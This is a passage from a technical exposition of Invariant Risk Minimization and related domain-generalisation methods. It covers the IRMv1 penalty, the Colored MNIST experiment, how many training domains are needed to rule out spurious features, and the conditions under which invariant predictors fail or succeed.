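The slope of the loss as w changes has no such jump. If the loss is convex in w, the slope is zero exactly when w is optimal. One problem remains, because shrinking φ and enlarging w by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged but can make the slope as small as one likes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w at the number 1 and let φ output the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

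minimise Σ_e [ L_e(φ) + κ · (d/dw L_e(w·φ) at w = 1)² ] over φ.

- L_e(φ) is the average loss in domain e. On its own, this term gives ERM.
- w is a dummy multiplier that stays at 1. The derivative measures whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in domain e. If it is zero, no small rescaling helps.
- Squaring the derivative penalises both directions and prevents a positive slope in one domain from cancelling a negative one in another.
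- κ ≥ 0 (usually written λ) sets the weight of the penalty. At κ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

For squared loss, the derivative is 2·E_e[φ(X)(φ(X) − Y)]. For the predictor φ = X1, the error φ − Y is minus the noise in Y, which is independent of X1, so the penalty is zero in both domains. For φ = 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, the expectation is 0.25 − 0.25σ². At σ² = 1 this is zero. At σ² = 4 it is −0.75, so the derivative is −1.5 and the penalty is 2.25. The negative sign means that scaling up the predictions would reduce the loss, and the best multiplier in that domain is 8/7.

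| Predictor | Loss, σ² = 1 | Loss, σ² = 4 | Penalty, σ² = 1 | Penalty, σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.29·X1 + 0.71·X2 (ERM) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Among linear predictors from X1 and X2, only X1 and the zero predictor have no penalty in either domain. The loss term then decides between them, and X1 has the lower total loss, at 5 compared with 10 for the zero predictor.

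At any finite κ, however, the best predictor keeps some weight on X2. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, distinguish penalties that remove a feature completely at some finite strength from penalties that only shrink its weight. IRMv1's penalty only shrinks the weight here, because a small weight b on X2, with the weight on X1 adjusted to suit, adds a penalty proportional to only b⁴. The best b is therefore about 0.1 at κ = 1,000 and still about 0.01 at κ = 1,000,000.

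In practice φ is a neural network, and the learner estimates the loss and the derivative from small batches of training examples. Squaring one noisy estimate of the derivative would overstate the penalty on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the estimates from two independent batches. The problem also remains non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss, whereas the original definition compares w with every other classifier. Kamath and colleagues show that some predictors pass the IRMv1 check but don't satisfy the original definition.

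### The coloured-digits experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a modified version of a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. The digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

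Suppose both the digit and the colour of an image suggest class 1. The label is then 1 with probability 92% in the first training domain, 96% in the second and 25% in the test domain. The two training domains differ more clearly when the digit suggests class 1 and the colour suggests class 0, where the label is 1 with probability 43% in the first and 25% in the second. A map that keeps both the digit and the colour therefore fails the invariance condition. Given only that the digit suggests class 1, the probability is 75% in all three domains.

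The paper reports these accuracies, with means and standard deviations over ten runs:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |

ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing in the test domain. IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test domain. The greyscale model shows what accuracy is possible when a learner is designed in advance to ignore colour.

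However, the IRM result is not source-only. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test domain, and ERM's settings arbitrarily. They repeated it with 100 random settings and squared loss. IRMv1 usually had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but the run that looked best on the training domains had a notably higher test loss than always predicting zero. The experiment shows that the penalty can steer a network away from colour, but not that a learner without test data would find the right settings. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's creators, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM was limited.

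### From the training domains to a new one

The constraint in IRM covers only the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues divide the problem of generalising to new domains into two steps. They argue that a predictor with low loss on the training domains also has low loss across all domains if it is invariant across all of them. The harder step is to show that invariance across the training domains implies invariance across all domains.

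Arjovsky and colleagues define "all domains" as those produced by any change to the equations of the inputs, provided that the average label given its direct causes stays the same and the label noise stays within a finite range. They relate the target to the source by assuming that it is one of these domains. If a disease changes so that the same exposure makes 60% of people ill instead of 30%, the new domain is outside the set, and no earlier data could have ruled out this change.

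Even for targets inside the set, spurious correlations must vary across the training domains while the relevant relations stay fixed. If σ² = 1 in both training domains of the regression example, then 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 is invariant across them and has half the loss of X1, so IRM selects it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, states this requirement and meets it in its experiments by generating training sets with different strengths of spurious correlation.

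With real data, the learner must use whatever groups are available. Splitting one dataset at random gives domains with the same distribution, which doesn't help. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create differences between domains but can also destroy the invariance. Peters and colleagues show that it is safe to split by a variable that the label doesn't influence, such as something recorded before the illness began.

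Source domains can differ without showing which candidate will work in the target domain. If Case C had a second source hospital with the same regions for each class, but with 70% of its patients ill instead of half, the maps "keep x1" and "keep x2" would both elicit invariant predictors with no errors at either hospital, so both would solve the IRM problem. The target clinic could be the one in Case C, where only x2 works, or the one in Case C′, where only x1 does. Another training domain would help only if x1 or x2 had a different relation to the label there. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a large enough number of sufficiently varied domains removes this ambiguity.

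## How many training domains does it take to rule out spurious features?

With a single training domain, every feature map elicits an invariant predictor, because there is no second domain in which the best classifier could differ. Each further domain adds a constraint that a map keeping spurious features must also satisfy. For linear predictors, we can count how many domains are needed to rule out every such map.

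### One equation per domain

In the regression example, X1 is a cause of the label, X2 is an effect of it, and the noise variance σ² changes between domains. The predictor a·X1 + b·X2 has zero IRMv1 penalty in a domain exactly when

(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1) + b²/σ² = 0.

The pairs (a, b) that solve this equation form an ellipse, and every predictor on it passes in that domain. A domain with a different σ² has a different ellipse. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b² times a non-zero number equal to 0, so b must be 0, and then a is 0 or 1. Only the zero predictor (a = 0) and X1 (a = 1) pass in both domains.

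With d inputs, each domain again adds one equation, which normally lowers the dimension of the solution set by one, so about d domains should leave only isolated points. This is a heuristic, because an equation removes no solutions if the earlier ones already imply it. For example, a new domain with the same σ² as an earlier one gives the same ellipse.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that the space of invariant features can only shrink as domains are added. Each new domain can therefore remove useful features as well as spurious ones.

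### The general-position theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a formal version of the heuristic for linear models. They assume that the label is γ · z_c plus noise, where z_c denotes the invariant features and the noise has mean zero and is independent of z_c. The learner sees a d-dimensional input X, which is a linear mixture of z_c and spurious features z_s. The spurious features may correlate with z_c and with the noise in any way, but some linear map must recover z_c from X.

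For a vector u and a domain e, define

q_e(u) = E_e[X Xᵀ] u − E_e[X · noise].

The training domains are in *linear general position* of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every non-zero u, the vectors q_e(u) together span more than d − r dimensions. By the theorem, if a linear map φ of rank r elicits an invariant predictor across such a set of training domains, it does so across all domains.

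To prove this, let v be the coefficients of the elicited predictor and v* those of γ · z_c, both written in terms of X. The predictor v is the best one on top of φ in domain e exactly when φ sends q_e(v − v*) to zero. So the vectors q_e(v − v*) all lie in the null space of φ, which has dimension d − r. If v differed from v*, general position would make them span more than d − r dimensions, which is impossible. Hence v = v*, and the predictor uses only the invariant features.

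General position excludes sets of domains that differ in too few ways. Suppose 50 hospitals draw on the same two patient populations in different proportions. The averages in q_e(u) are then mixtures of two fixed values, so the 50 vectors span at most two dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, given enough domains, failures of general position have measure zero, so a small random change to the covariances almost surely removes them.

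Real problems may still have structure that makes general position fail, as the regression example does. The feature 2·X1 − X2 is uncorrelated with the label for every σ², so the best classifier on top of it is always the zero predictor. General position of degree 1 therefore fails no matter how many domains there are. This failure is harmless because IRM selects X1 over the zero predictor, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

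The required number of domains depends on the rank of the map. With 10 invariant and 100 spurious dimensions (d = 110), a map that keeps exactly the invariant ones has rank 10 and needs 112 domains, while a map of rank 1 needs 220. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the IRM objective doesn't control the rank. They also note that the theorem gives no lower bound, so it doesn't establish how IRM behaves with fewer domains.

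### The Gaussian model

To find out, Rosenfeld and colleagues study a classification problem in which one can calculate everything. In domain e:

- The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
- The invariant features z_c are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in each of d_c dimensions.
- The spurious features z_s are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² in each of d_s dimensions.
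- The learner sees x = f(z_c, z_s), where f is injective, so that the features are in principle recoverable.

Only μ_e and σ_e² depend on the domain. The linear result assumes that f is linear and that the learner has unlimited data from every training domain. The *optimal invariant predictor* recovers z_c, ignores z_s, and gives z_c the weights 2μ_c/σ_c². In any single domain, the best weights on z_s are 2μ_e/σ_e². A predictor that uses them does better in that domain, but it can fail badly in a new one where μ_e points in the opposite direction.

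Suppose there is one training domain and one spurious dimension, with d_c = 1, μ_c = 1, μ_e = 2, both variances 1, and equally likely classes. The invariant predictor uses the sign of z_c and errs 15.9% of the time. With only one domain, every feature map is feasible, including the one that keeps both features. The best classifier on that map is the sign of 2z_c + 4z_s, which errs only 1.3% of the time, so IRM selects it. In a new domain with μ_e = −2, this classifier errs 91% of the time, while the invariant predictor still errs 15.9%.

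The same thing can happen with more domains if there are enough spurious dimensions. We look for a direction p of length 1 and a number c > 0 such that

p · μ_e = c·σ_e² in every training domain.

This is one linear equation per domain, and p has d_s coordinates. If there are at most d_s domains and their means are linearly independent, a solution exists. The single feature p · z_s then has mean y·c·σ_e² and variance σ_e², so its best weight is 2c in every domain, even though its distribution changes. The map that keeps z_c and p · z_s therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and it has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor because p · z_s adds information about the label.

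If the classes are balanced, the feature p · z_s alone, without z_c, beats the invariant predictor in any domain where c·σ_e exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. In simulations with randomly drawn means, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this advantage lasted until there were roughly d_s − d_c domains, or about 90 with 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions.

Their theorem also shows that if there are more than d_s domains and the means and variances satisfy some non-degeneracy conditions, every linear map that elicits a non-zero invariant predictor does not depend on z_s, and IRM returns the optimal invariant predictor.

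However, d_s + 1 domains are not always enough, because no set of that size can satisfy the theorem's condition on the variances. In the example above, IRM still uses z_s after we add a second domain with μ_e = 3 and σ_e² = 3. The best weight on z_s alone is 4 in the first domain and 2 in the second, but the best weight on the mixed feature z_c + z_s/3 is 3 in both. The mixed feature has an error of 5.7% in the first domain and 4.2% in the second, so IRM still selects it over z_c. If the spurious mean in the second domain changes sign, the mixed feature's error there rises to 50%.

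Counting the unknowns gives the exact number of domains needed. A feasible map can use z_s only if some non-zero direction b and two numbers k and c satisfy 2b · μ_e = k·σ_e² + c in every domain. This condition has d_s + 2 unknowns and gives one linear equation per domain, so d_s + 2 domains are enough to rule out z_s unless their parameters happen to make the equations dependent. If all the variances are equal, k and c merge into one unknown and d_s + 1 domains are enough.

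Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran IRM on data from the model, with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on the training distribution. With up to six domains, IRM mostly matched ERM and failed when the spurious means changed sign. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. But training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

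These thresholds apply to linear maps. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, for non-linear f, IRM can fail unless the training domains nearly cover the possible domains.

### Methods that need fewer domains

IRM only requires the average label given the features to be the same in every domain. In the Gaussian model, the whole distribution of z_c within each class also stays the same. A method that uses this gets many more equations from each domain.

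*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) compares second moments, the averages of products of pairs of features, within each class. If a projection from d to r dimensions removes all spurious features, these moments form the same r × r matrix in every domain. Each domain therefore gives about r² equations for the projection's r × d entries. By a rough count, slightly more than d/r domains should be enough, which is slightly more than 11 when d = 110 and r = 10.

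In each round, their algorithm takes a new batch of training domains, finds the projection with the most dimensions for which the second moments agree across the batch, and applies it. It stops when r dimensions remain. Choosing the largest projection that qualifies ensures that no invariant dimension is lost. The algorithm uses new domains each round because a projection may happen to make some spurious features agree across one batch, but these features are unlikely to agree across the next.

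The proof assumes that each domain's spurious covariance is an arbitrary matrix plus a random matrix drawn independently for that domain. With high probability, each round then removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so the number of rounds grows as log d_s, or about seven rounds for 100 spurious dimensions. The theorem doesn't give an exact number of domains, because the number per round includes unspecified constants and further logarithmic factors. If every round used three domains, as the last round does in the proof, the total would be 21.

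The random covariances don't help IRM or ERM. For IRM, Chen and colleagues prove that with at most d_s domains and linearly independent means, there is a purely spurious feature with the same best weight in every domain. For ERM, they construct problems in which any linear classifier whose training accuracy exceeds a threshold errs at least half the time once the spurious means change sign. That threshold can be barely above 50% when the spurious dimensions far outnumber the invariant ones.

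In tests on Gaussian data with 32 spurious dimensions, 3 to 15 training domains and 1,000 examples per domain, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains. CORAL, an older method that matches means and covariances while training the classifier, also needed far fewer domains than ERM or IRM.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, calculate the spurious directions directly. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes the average input of class 1 in each domain. z_c contributes equally to this average in every domain, so any difference between two domains' averages points in a spurious direction. If there are d_s + 1 domains and none of their averages is an affine combination of the others, the differences span all the spurious directions. ISR-Mean then projects the inputs onto the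 directions perpendicular to these and runs ERM on the result. In the two-domain example where IRM failed, the class-1 averages are (1, 2) and (1, 3), which differ only in z_s, so ISR-Mean drops z_s.

More classes give more averages to compare, so fewer domains are needed. According to *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), an extended version of this work, about d_s/k + 1 domains are enough for k classes and d_s spurious dimensions. For ten classes and 100 spurious dimensions, that is 11 domains.

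The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances within a class. If x = A z_c + B z_s, this covariance is

σ_c² A Aᵀ + σ_e² B Bᵀ.

Subtracting the covariance of one domain from that of another cancels the first term and leaves a multiple of B Bᵀ, which reveals all the spurious directions. Two domains are therefore enough, whatever d_s is, as long as their spurious variances differ. This result relies on the model's assumption that a single number σ_e² sets the variance of every spurious dimension. If only 60 out of 100 spurious dimensions changed in variance between the two domains, the subtraction would reveal only those 60.

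The table compares the requirements for linear maps, with 10 invariant and 100 spurious dimensions.

| Method | Domains needed | For d_s = 100 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues | more than d − r + d/r | 112 for a map of rank 10 | general position |
| IRM, Gaussian model | d_s + 1 if the spurious variances are equal, otherwise up to d_s + 2 | 101 or 102 | non-degenerate means and variances |
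| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | 101 | invariant features have the same mean within each class; no spurious mean is an affine combination of the others |
| Iterative feature matching | order of log d_s, times further logarithmic factors | about seven rounds, batch size unspecified | invariant features have the same distribution within each class; random spurious covariances |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | invariant features have the same covariance within each class; all spurious variances change together |

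The last three methods can discard features that IRM would keep. If one hospital sees more advanced cases of a disease, its ill patients may have a higher average level of a blood marker than ill patients elsewhere. ISR-Mean would discard the marker as spurious because of this difference, even if a given marker level implies the same probability of illness at every hospital.

### Samples per domain

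These theorems assume unlimited data from each training domain, as does *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025), which lists "sufficient and diverse domains" among its conditions for generalisation. For finite samples, *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a rule in which the number of examples needed per domain falls to a fixed minimum as domains are added. The proof has a gap because it assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data fits at least as well as a separate classifier for each domain. If two domains give the same inputs opposite labels, the pooled classifier is wrong half the time on average, however many examples there are.

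*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the sample sizes that IRM and ERM need. Its version of IRM minimises the average loss among predictors whose penalty is at most ε. The result depends on whether the two methods converge to the same solution.

Under covariate shift they are. The average label given the full input is then the same in every domain, so the predictor that outputs this average is invariant and also has the lowest loss. Suppose the class contains this predictor and |H| predictors in total, and that L and L′ bound the loss and its derivative. To come within ν of the lowest loss with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

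- for ERM, (8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ) examples in total
- for IRM, the larger of (8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ).

With L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 predictors, that is about 8,500 examples for ERM and 9,000 for IRM. The IRM penalty brings no benefit here, but it needs only slightly more examples. This result requires every domain to cover the whole input space, so it does not apply to Cases A to C.

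ERM and IRM reach different solutions if a spurious feature is an effect of the label (anti-causal data) or shares a hidden cause with it (confounded data). ERM then keeps using that feature however much data it has. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ) examples bring IRM's coefficients within √ε of the ideal ones. With the same numbers as before, that is about 17,000 examples for a distance of 0.32 and 1.7 million for a distance of 0.1. The proof also assumes a stronger form of general position, which requires at least as many domains as inputs. For polynomial models of degree p, the number of domains grows as the p-th power of the number of inputs, so 20 inputs and degree 2 would require on the order of 400 domains.

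They tested the distinction on four versions of the coloured digits, with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. In the covariate-shift version, the digit alone determines the label, and colour is correlated with the label only because of how they selected the images. IRM and ERM had similar test errors in this version. In the original version, where the label influences the colour, IRM had lower test error than ERM at every sample size. In the confounded version, the same random variable that flips the label also affects the colour. ERM's test error was about 70%, and IRM's was about 45%, only slightly better than guessing.

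## When does an invariant predictor still fail on a new domain?

The domain counts above were derived assuming linear feature maps and an exact solution to the IRM problem. In practice, learners use IRMv1 and neural networks, often on classification tasks in which the invariant features determine the label. Each of these differences can make IRM fail, sometimes even with infinitely many training domains.

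### A predictor that passes the IRMv1 check

Kamath and colleagues reduce the coloured-digits experiment to two signals. The label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. X1 stands for the digit and differs from Y in 10% of examples in every domain. X2 stands for the colour and differs from Y with probability r, which is 0.2 in one training domain, 0.25 in the other and 0.9 in the target.

Consider predictors that output u when both signals are 1 and v when X1 = 1 and X2 = −1, with the opposite outputs when both signals change sign. A predictor that ignores colour has u = v. For squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in a domain exactly when

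(0.9 − 0.8r)·u² + (0.1 + 0.8r)·v² = (0.9 − r)·u + (r − 0.1)·v.

Both sides are linear in r, so if the equation holds for two values of r, it holds for all of them. Comparing the terms that contain r gives u = v or u + v = 1.25. If u = v, the solutions are u = v = 0 and u = v = 0.8. If u + v = 1.25, the solutions are (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956). The last two solutions use colour but pass the IRMv1 check in every domain, so adding training domains can't exclude them.

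They pass because IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all predictions together would reduce the loss in each domain. For example, the predictor (0.956, 0.294) predicts 0.956 when both signals are 1, which is too high because the average label is 0.946 in the first training domain and 0.929 in the second. It predicts 0.294 when only X1 is 1, which is too low because the average labels are 0.385 and 0.5. These two errors cancel in the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale. Exact IRM would reject this predictor, because a different w could correct each value separately.

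The table gives half the mean squared error, the loss that Kamath and colleagues use.

| Predictor | u | v | Loss, r = 0.2 | Loss, r = 0.25 | Target loss, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large κ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper reports a target loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the predictor it gives has a loss of 0.30. IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does. As κ grows, its solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to (0.956, 0.294), so strengthening the penalty increases the target loss.

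The failure is in the predicted probabilities rather than the classifications. All three non-zero predictors have the same sign as X1, so each misclassifies 10% of examples in every domain. But when both signals are 1 in the target, the label is 1 only half the time, while IRMv1's output corresponds to a probability of 98%. This error matters to a clinic that acts on predicted probabilities.

The two extra solutions exist only if the digit is wrong less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). The problem did not appear in the original coloured-digits experiment because the digit is wrong 25% of the time there. Training domains with weaker colour correlations also help. If r averages between 0.29 and 0.71, IRMv1 selects the predictor that ignores colour. The general fix is to compare w with non-linear alternatives too, as the definition requires, but Kamath and colleagues left open how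 to do this in practice.

In their experiments with neural networks on coloured digits, the failure was milder than the calculation predicts, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same target loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed the greyscale image and the colour separately, a setup closer to the two-signal problem.

Finite samples can also make IRMv1 fail. Kamath and colleagues took three domains with a digit error of 25%, in which exact IRM and IRMv1 both succeed, and changed the error rates by up to half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. With a very large κ, IRMv1 then returned the zero predictor, because no other predictor satisfied all three constraints exactly. A suitable κ therefore depends on the sample size.

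### A correct invariance that gives the wrong predictor

Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor when several invariant predictors exist. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, X1 takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ depends on the domain, and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. In every domain, the average label given X1 is 0.3·X1, and the average label given X2 is 0.3·X2. X1 and X2 therefore each give an invariant predictor when used alone, but using both together does not give one for almost all choices of two or more training domains.

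The loss is 0.47 for the X1 predictor and 0.47 + 0.09θ for the X2 predictor. If θ is −0.1 in one training domain and −0.05 in another, the X2 predictor has the lower loss in both, so IRM selects it. In a target domain with θ = 0.3, X2 is almost always 0 and carries little information. The X2 predictor's loss rises to 0.497, barely below the 0.5 from always predicting zero, while the X1 predictor's loss is still 0.47.

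Adding more training domains with negative θ would not change which predictor is chosen. The choice would change if the features and the label were required to have the same joint distribution in every domain, because any predictor that met this requirement would have the same loss in every domain. But no predictor can meet it if the proportion of ill patients differs between hospitals. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the possible domains.

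### Non-linear maps can hide spurious features

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a failure in their Gaussian model that a learner would hardly notice during training. Suppose every spurious feature has variance 1. In each training domain, the spurious features z_s then cluster around one mean for each class. Draw a ball around each of these means, large enough to contain nearly all the examples in its cluster. Now define a feature map as follows:

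- If z_s lies in one of the balls, the map outputs only the invariant features z_c.
- If z_s lies outside all the balls, the map outputs both z_c and z_s.

The classifier on top uses the invariant weights for z_c and the weights that ERM would choose for z_s. This predictor is the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

With 100 spurious dimensions and balls of radius 14.1, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. The IRMv1 penalty is proportional to the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero. A learner would need about 270,000 examples to expect one that distinguishes this predictor from the invariant one.

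If a target's class means are 20 units from the centre of every ball, the nearest point of any ball is 5.9 standard deviations away. With ten training domains, and so 20 balls, fewer than one target example in ten million falls inside a ball, so the predictor behaves like ERM on practically the whole target. The means of two domains are typically about this far apart (21 units) if each coordinate of the spurious mean varies between domains with a standard deviation of 1.5.

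The predictor can do much worse than guessing on the target domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, and ERM's weights were reasonably predictive in every training domain, the target risk exceeds 0.975 minus the small fraction of examples inside the balls.

The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, but the IRMv1 objective does not discourage training from finding it. Outside the balls, it has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor because it uses more information, and this can outweigh its tiny penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that training domains covering nearly the whole range of possible domains would prevent the failure, but ERM would then work too. Choosing a class Φ without maps that switch behaviour in this way would also prevent it, but might exclude the map that recovers z_c.

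### Why classification needs overlapping supports

In linear regression, observing the invariant features over a small range is enough to determine their coefficients and therefore the predictions everywhere. Class labels give less information. In Case A, the source patients have marker values between 0 and 1 if healthy and between 3 and 4 if ill. Thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5 both fit, so the source data don't determine the diagnosis of a target patient with a marker value of 2, even for a predictor that uses only the marker.

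*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves an impossibility theorem for source-only training. It assumes that a hyperplane in the space of invariant features determines the label, up to random flips with a fixed probability below one half. If the training values of these features are bounded and leave a gap around the hyperplane, a slightly tilted hyperplane fits the training data just as well. Every deterministic learner therefore has error above the flip probability in some domain with the same labelling rule, no matter how many domains it trains on.

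The repair is *support overlap*: in every new domain, the invariant features must take only values that occur in some training domain. How often each value occurs may change. (In the Statistical IRM assumption, the requirement that the map be contracting plays this part.)

IRM can still fail if the invariant features are *fully informative*, meaning that once they are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. Ahuja and colleagues consider most human-labelled datasets to be like this, since people label a picture of a cow by the animal, not the background.

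Their example has an invariant feature x_c that is 0 or 1 and equals the label. A spurious feature x_s agrees with x_c with some probability between one half and one, which varies between domains. Consider the rules that predict class 1 if

a·(x_c − ½) + b·(x_s − ½) ≥ 0.

Every rule with a > |b| makes no errors in any training domain, so it is optimal in all of them. The map that keeps both features therefore satisfies the IRM constraint for misclassification risk. Infinitely many training domains wouldn't change this, because using x_s can't improve on a rule that already makes no errors.

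Using x_s does no harm if it is always 0 or 1 in the target as well. But if a = 1 and b = 0.5, and the target has x_s = −1 in class 1 and x_s = 2 in class 0, the rule misclassifies every example. Case B has the same problem, because the target's x1 values lie outside the source range. In case C, x1 and x2 each have the same range in the target as in the source, but they occur in combinations that the source never contains, so it isn't enough for each feature to stay within its own range. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed if the training domains cover the joint support of the invariant and spurious features.

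### What the information bottleneck adds

To exclude unnecessary spurious features, Ahuja and colleagues add an *information bottleneck*, which favours representations that carry less information about the input, as measured by entropy. In the example above, if x_s agrees with x_c 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both features has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while one that keeps only x_c has an entropy of 1 bit. Keeping only x_s also gives 1 bit but causes errors. The lowest-entropy representation that allows perfect classification therefore keeps only x_c.

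In their linear theorem, each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant features plus independent noise with mean zero. A classifier that uses such a feature passes some of this noise on to its output, which raises the output's entropy. Removing the noise lowers the entropy without causing errors, since a linear rule that is right for every noise value is also right for the average one. The resulting classifier depends only on the invariant features. The practical version adds a penalty on the variance of the predictor's output to the IRMv1 objective.

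The bottleneck can't replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label indicates whether two fair invariant bits differ, but is flipped at random 20% of the time. A spurious bit matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 85% in another. The bottleneck favours the spurious bit because it is simpler and more accurate than the two invariant bits. The invariance constraint excludes it because its accuracy differs between the domains.

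This table shows when each method succeeds in the linear problems. "Bottleneck" means adding the entropy term. When the invariant features are only partially informative, IRM needs enough training domains to succeed.

| Task | Invariant features fully informative? | Support overlap | ERM | IRM | ERM + bottleneck | IRM + bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | yes | invariant and spurious | yes | yes | yes | yes |
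| Classification | yes | invariant only | no | no | yes | yes |
| Classification | no | invariant and spurious | no | yes | no | yes |
| Classification | no | invariant only | no | no | no | yes |
| Regression | yes | not needed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Regression | no | not needed | no | yes | no | yes |

The combination in the last column succeeds in every row, but it was less reliable in tests on synthetic data. On a classification problem with fully informative features and three training domains, its error was zero, compared with 45% for IRM alone. With six domains, its error was 43%, while ERM with the bottleneck had 2%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help on another dataset where the combination lagged.

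The theorem also depends on the spurious features being noisy versions of the invariant ones. In Case C, x1 and x2 have the same entropy and both classify the source perfectly. The bottleneck rules out keeping both but does not favour x2 over x1, so Cases C and C′ remain indistinguishable.

### When IRM minimises the worst-case risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result without assuming linearity or Gaussian data. They divide the input into x1 and x2 and let the possible domains be all distributions in which the label has the same conditional distribution given x1. Every solution of the exact IRM problem then minimises the worst-case loss over these domains, if the following conditions hold:

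- Every continuous feature map that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains.
- The training domains together cover all values of x1.
- The feature space has enough dimensions to preserve x1.
- For regression, the label has a continuous conditional density given x1. For classification with cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible at every value of x1.

Here "invariant" means that the whole distribution of the label given the features is the same across domains, not just its average.

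The best predictor from x1 alone minimises the worst-case loss because, for any domain, there is another with the same distribution of x1 and the label in which x2 is pure noise. The x1 predictor has the same loss in both domains, and no other predictor can beat it when x2 is noise. The harder part of the proof shows that a map invariant across all these domains can depend only on x1, so IRM selects the best predictor from x1.

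The condition on classification excludes labels that are fully determined by x1. If x1 determines the label, a map that keeps both x1 and x2 is invariant in every domain, so requiring invariance doesn't remove x2. This happens in Cases A to C. The theorem is also consistent with the example of the two invariant signals, because that example allows only domains in which X2 is invariant too. Toyota and Fukumizu allow many more domains, including some in which x2 is misleading.

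The first condition is the most demanding, and Toyota and Fukumizu know of no general way to guarantee it in their setting. Kamath and colleagues have a partial answer for smaller families of domains. Suppose that inputs and labels take finitely many values and that a few parameters determine each domain. If all probabilities are analytic functions of these parameters (equal to a convergent power series near every point), then almost any two training domains are enough to identify all the invariances that exact IRM needs. This is because the difference between two domains' average labels at a given feature value is also analytic, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Almost no pair of domains therefore makes a false invariance look true. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough,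 because the distributions can start to change in a new way outside the training range.

These results concern exact constraints. For penalties of finite strength, Wang and colleagues derive a range of strengths that remove a spurious feature while keeping a stable one, if the spurious feature's predictive power is low enough relative to its sensitivity to the domain. IRMv1, whose penalty only shrinks spurious features, has no such range, and its path can drop suddenly at large penalty strengths. They add that finitely many training domains don't determine a feature's sensitivity without further assumptions.

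### Necessary and sufficient conditions

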